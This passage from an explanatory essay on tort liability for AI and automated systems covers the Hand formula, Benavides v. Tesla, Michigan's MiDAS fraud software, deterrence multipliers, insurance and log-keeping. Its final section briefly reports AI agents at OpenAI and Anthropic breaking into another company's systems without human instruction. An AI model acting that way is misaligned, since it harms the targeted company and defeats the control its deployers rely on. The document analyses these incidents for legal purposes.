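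The company can also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the fault with the most advanced knowledge available while the mower was under its control. Lawyers call this the *development risk defence*, and it requires more than showing that the company itself didn't know. The defence should fail here, since a test with a kneeling dummy at sunset would have exposed the fault. It is more likely to succeed for an AI system whose error nobody knew how to look for, although member states may exclude the defence for particular types of product.

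In the United States the rules vary by state, but a negligence claim generally depends on what the company should have done. Judges and lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose the sunset test costs $50,000 and the injury $300,000. If a reasonable engineer in April 2027 would have put the chance of such an injury at 1 in 10, P × L is $30,000, and the company was entitled to skip the test. If several owners had reported close calls by 2028, the same engineer might have put the chance at 1 in 2. P × L is then $150,000, and the company was negligent if it still ran no test.

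The neighbour's case therefore depends on warning signs and records of who knew about them. American courts let claimants demand a wide range of documents before trial, and they can penalise a company that destroys records when it expects a lawsuit. They seldom penalise companies whose machines routinely overwrite their video or companies that never collected complaints. The neighbour would usually have two or three years to sue, and many states count from when she discovered the injury or should have. She could also bring a product liability claim, which is nominally strict, but many states' courts judge a design by whether a safer one was feasible and the danger was foreseeable, so she would need much of the same evidence.

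### Why foreseeability is hard to prove

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. Whether an error counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly the court describes the danger. Anyone could foresee that a camera-guided mower will sometimes fail to detect a person, but hardly anyone could foresee that one particular update would make it fail to detect kneeling people at sunset. If the court accepts the broad description, the victim has to name a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken against errors it could not specify. The narrow description makes the precaution obvious, but the company can then reply that nobody expected the danger.

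A victim's claim is strongest when a precaution would have prevented the harm even if nobody knew what was causing the failure, such as a bumper that stops the blades on contact or the check on outgoing orders that Knight Capital lacked. Some risks have no such precaution. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot prevent AI agents from harming outsiders. In that case, the victims of a careful company would get nothing under negligence law.

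### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Prosecutors in Tempe charged the test car's operator but not Uber, while a civil jury in Florida was able to blame both a driver and a carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance system through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while bending to look for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

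In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, which together make up Tesla's third of a total loss of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which courts impose to punish and deter.

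Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reports. Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber has asked the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that it would require carmakers to adopt non-standard features. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive award to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation,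 that limit would be about $128 million.

The new EU directive would treat such a case differently, because under it a manufacturer cannot pay less just because a third party, such as an inattentive driver, also contributed to the harm. If a court found the car defective, the victims could collect the whole $129 million from the manufacturer, which would have to pursue the driver for his share. The victims could not claim the $200 million under the directive, which provides only for compensation.

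### Michigan's fraud software

The Key Largo crash was obvious at once, but some people whom Michigan's unemployment agency accused of fraud learned of the accusation only when the agency took their money. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency's Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) issued tens of thousands of fraud findings, many without human involvement. The agency demanded repayment with penalties and interest, and seized wages and tax refunds.

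The software followed simple rules. For example, it recorded fraud if a claimant failed to return a questionnaire, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The agency also took the wages that employers reported for each quarter and spread them evenly across its weeks. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job, the average was $500 for every week, so the worker seemed to have hidden eight weeks' pay. The agency had averaged wages in 72 per cent of one batch of 6,872 findings that it reversed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

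Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93 per cent of the findings were wrong. This often-repeated figure comes from a partial review of 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The state then reviewed all 62,784 unappealed fraud cases from the period. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that it reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which staff had also taken part, or about 70 per cent overall. The agency said that in most reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Staff involvement may have prevented some errors, but staff may also have handled a different mix of cases.

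The courts had to decide whether three victims had sued in time. Michigan law allowed six months from the event that gave rise to the claim. The first court counted from the notices that cleared people of fraud, and the Court of Appeals counted from the notices that accused them. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected both dates and held that the period began when the state took the victims' property, because they had lost nothing until then.

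| Plaintiff | Accused of fraud | First seizure | Joined the lawsuit | Counting from accusation | Counting from seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant Bauserman | 3 December 2014 | 16 June 2015 | 9 September 2015 | Too late (9 months) | In time (under 3 months) |
| Teddy Broe | 15 July 2014 | May 2015 | 19 October 2015 | Too late (15 months) | In time (about 5 months) |
| Karl Williams | 22 June 2012 | By 16 May 2014 | 19 October 2015 | Too late (40 months) | Too late (17 months) |

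If the Court of Appeals' decision had stood, Broe would have lost his claim because of notices he said he never saw, which the agency had sent to an online account he stopped using once he found work. Williams lost under the Supreme Court's rule, although the agency was still collecting money from him. That rule helps people who soon notice a missing tax refund, but a deadline of six months from the loss is little use to someone who cannot see the loss or does not know that software caused it. The EU directive's deadline of three years from discovery would be fairer to such victims, but the directive does not cover purely financial harm.

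MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the victims could receive money damages, and the state then settled for $20 million (Michigan Public, 2022). The Michigan Attorney General announced final approval in January 2024 (*Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people shared in the settlement after waiting nearly nine years (Ford School, 2024). The agency had separately begun refunding $20.8 million after its own reviews. In a related case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, two contractors that had worked on the system argued that the injuries could not fairly be traced to them.

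### The deterrence argument

Those 3,000 people were about 7.5 per cent of the people wrongly accused. If so few victims recover their losses in court, liability also does little to make organisations careful. Economists have an argument about how much courts should award in such cases:

1. A company pays for a precaution only if the precaution saves it at least as much as it costs.
2. If the company has to pay for all the harm it causes, preventing a dollar of harm saves it a dollar.
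3. It will then take every precaution that prevents more harm than it costs.
4. If victims trace only a share p of the harms to the company, preventing a dollar of harm saves it only p dollars on average, so it takes too few precautions.
5. To restore the full incentive, courts must set damages D so that the average payment equals the harm H. That requires p × D = H, or D = H/p.

If victims trace a $10 million harm to the company responsible one time in four, damages must be $40 million for the company's expected liability to equal the harm. Suppose a $4 million monitor would prevent the harm. If damages were $10 million, the company would expect the monitor to save it only $2.5 million and would not buy it. Raising damages to $40 million increases the expected saving to $10 million, so the company would buy the monitor.

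Punitive damages are the closest American law comes to this multiplier. The total award in *Benavides* is 5.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would be the right multiple if victims traced about 18 per cent of such harms. That percentage seems low for fatal crashes, which people always notice, though they may not suspect the software. The Washington Legal Foundation makes a different objection, that punitive damages are for punishing wrongdoing. Under the deterrence argument, blame is irrelevant, so a court should multiply damages even for an honest mistake if such mistakes usually go untraced.

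Nobody knows p, the share of harms that victims trace to the company, because nobody can count the harms they fail to trace. If a court assumes that victims trace one harm in four and multiplies damages by four, but they actually trace one in two, the company pays twice the harm it causes and may abandon a useful product. Premise 1 is also doubtful, because managers may care more about this year's launch than about a lawsuit six years later, which is how long the verdict in *Benavides* took.

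### When a company cannot pay, or would rather not know

If a company has a one in four chance of being held liable for a $10 million harm, a court would have to award $40 million to make its expected loss equal the harm. But a company with $5 million in assets expects to lose at most $1.25 million, however large the award. A disaster that killed thousands of people could cause more damage than any company could pay for, and no payment would compensate the dead. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where someone was hurt but the harm could have been catastrophic, so that companies pay for the risk while they still can. But a court would have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that never happened.

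Liability can also discourage a company from looking for its own faults. Reed and colleagues observe that a company with minimal monitoring can plausibly plead ignorance, while one that monitors rigorously collects evidence against itself. Suppose a fault will do $10 million of harm if nobody looks for it, and victims have a one-in-four chance of tracing that harm to the company. A search costing $0.5 million would find the fault early and limit the harm to $4 million, but its records would let victims trace the harm every time.

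| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to victims | $10 million | $4 million |
| Company's expected cost if damages equal the harm | $2.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Company's expected cost if courts always award four times the harm | $10 million | $16.5 million |
| Company's expected cost if courts award H/p, using the true p each time | $10 million | $4.5 million |

The search costs $500,000 and prevents $6 million of harm, but if damages equal the harm, the company saves $2 million by not searching. A fixed multiplier strengthens that incentive. The company searches only if the court reduces the multiplier because the search made the harm easier to trace. For similar reasons, the aviation reporting system waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own mistakes.

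### Strict liability, insurance and logs

Strict liability removes one reason for a company to avoid learning about faults. In a negligence case, evidence that the company knew about a fault raises P, the probability of harm in Hand's formula, and may decide the case. Under strict liability, the company owes the same whether it knew or not. But it still pays nothing for harms that nobody traces to it, so the figures in the table apply under strict liability too.

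Compulsory insurance, which most countries already require of drivers, is the best way to cover damages that companies cannot pay. Victims can collect up to the policy's limit even if the company is bankrupt. Insurers also have a reason to insist on staged releases or independent audits before they offer cover. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident unless careless companies pay higher premiums, and insurers need records of past losses to tell which companies are careless.

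A duty to keep logs raises p, the share of harms that victims can trace. If better logs let victims trace three harms in four instead of one in four, the award needed for a $10 million harm falls from $40 million to about $13 million, which more companies could pay. Reed and colleagues note that Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to monitor them and keep logs. The minimum period is six months. A person who realises after a year that such a system injured them would have three more years to sue under the product directive, but the log might be gone. Keeping logs until claims expire would cost more and would mean storing personal data for longer. Someone also has to read the logs. Anthropic held the records of its earliest incident for about seven months before finding it.

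Keeping logs for longer looks like the best first step, because strict liability and insurance both do little for victims who cannot trace the harm to its source. Longer log-keeping would not help victims collect from an insolvent company, so small companies running systems that can do great damage would still need insurance.

### Liability for AI agents

Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that nobody was sure who would be liable if an agent broke into a company without human instruction, but courts and regulators have been unwilling to blame the software. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, recalls that Air Canada argued its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The chairman of the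 Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Reed and colleagues describe a Dutch case similar to Michigan's, in which the tax authority's scoring system flagged thousands of minority benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument.

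Schneier concludes that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that the deployer answers for it much as a company answers for its human staff. That identifies the defendant but leaves open the standard for judging what the agent did. Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility for both human agents and machines depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the company took. If courts apply that test, victims will again have to prove what a company could have foreseen about an opaque system. They would not have to prove this if courts asked only whether the same act would have been wrong for a person, as breaking into Hugging Face's systems plainly would have been. Foreseeability might have been easier than usual to prove in that incident anyway, because OpenAI's staff had traced a security alert to the agents two weeks earlier.

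Reed and colleagues are especially doubtful about supervision after the event. A regulator normally investigates a failure, finds its cause and requires other companies to guard against it. They argue that an agent's exact response is unpredictable and that investigators cannot reproduce it, rely on the agent's explanation of itself, or learn much from one breach about whether the same service will commit another. They want regulators to act before harm occurs and to place duties on AI developers as well as on the companies that use their models. Microsoft funded the research, though the proposal would add to the duties of developers like Microsoft.

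Anthropic's experiments with restarted models suggest that investigators can learn something from a past failure if the transcripts survive. But a single run could mislead a court, since the one model that stopped its attack may have done so by luck.

Some insurers, meanwhile, have been withdrawing cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses excluding harm from generative AI to their general liability policies. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for the industry, wrote the clauses, and each insurer decides whether to use them. One reason for caution is that many customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million a year and hardly ever more than $20 million. If they all come from one shared fault,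 it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive the bad year. A government that made insurance compulsory for AI agents would probably have to cover part of that loss itself, or limit how many companies one insurer could cover for the same model.
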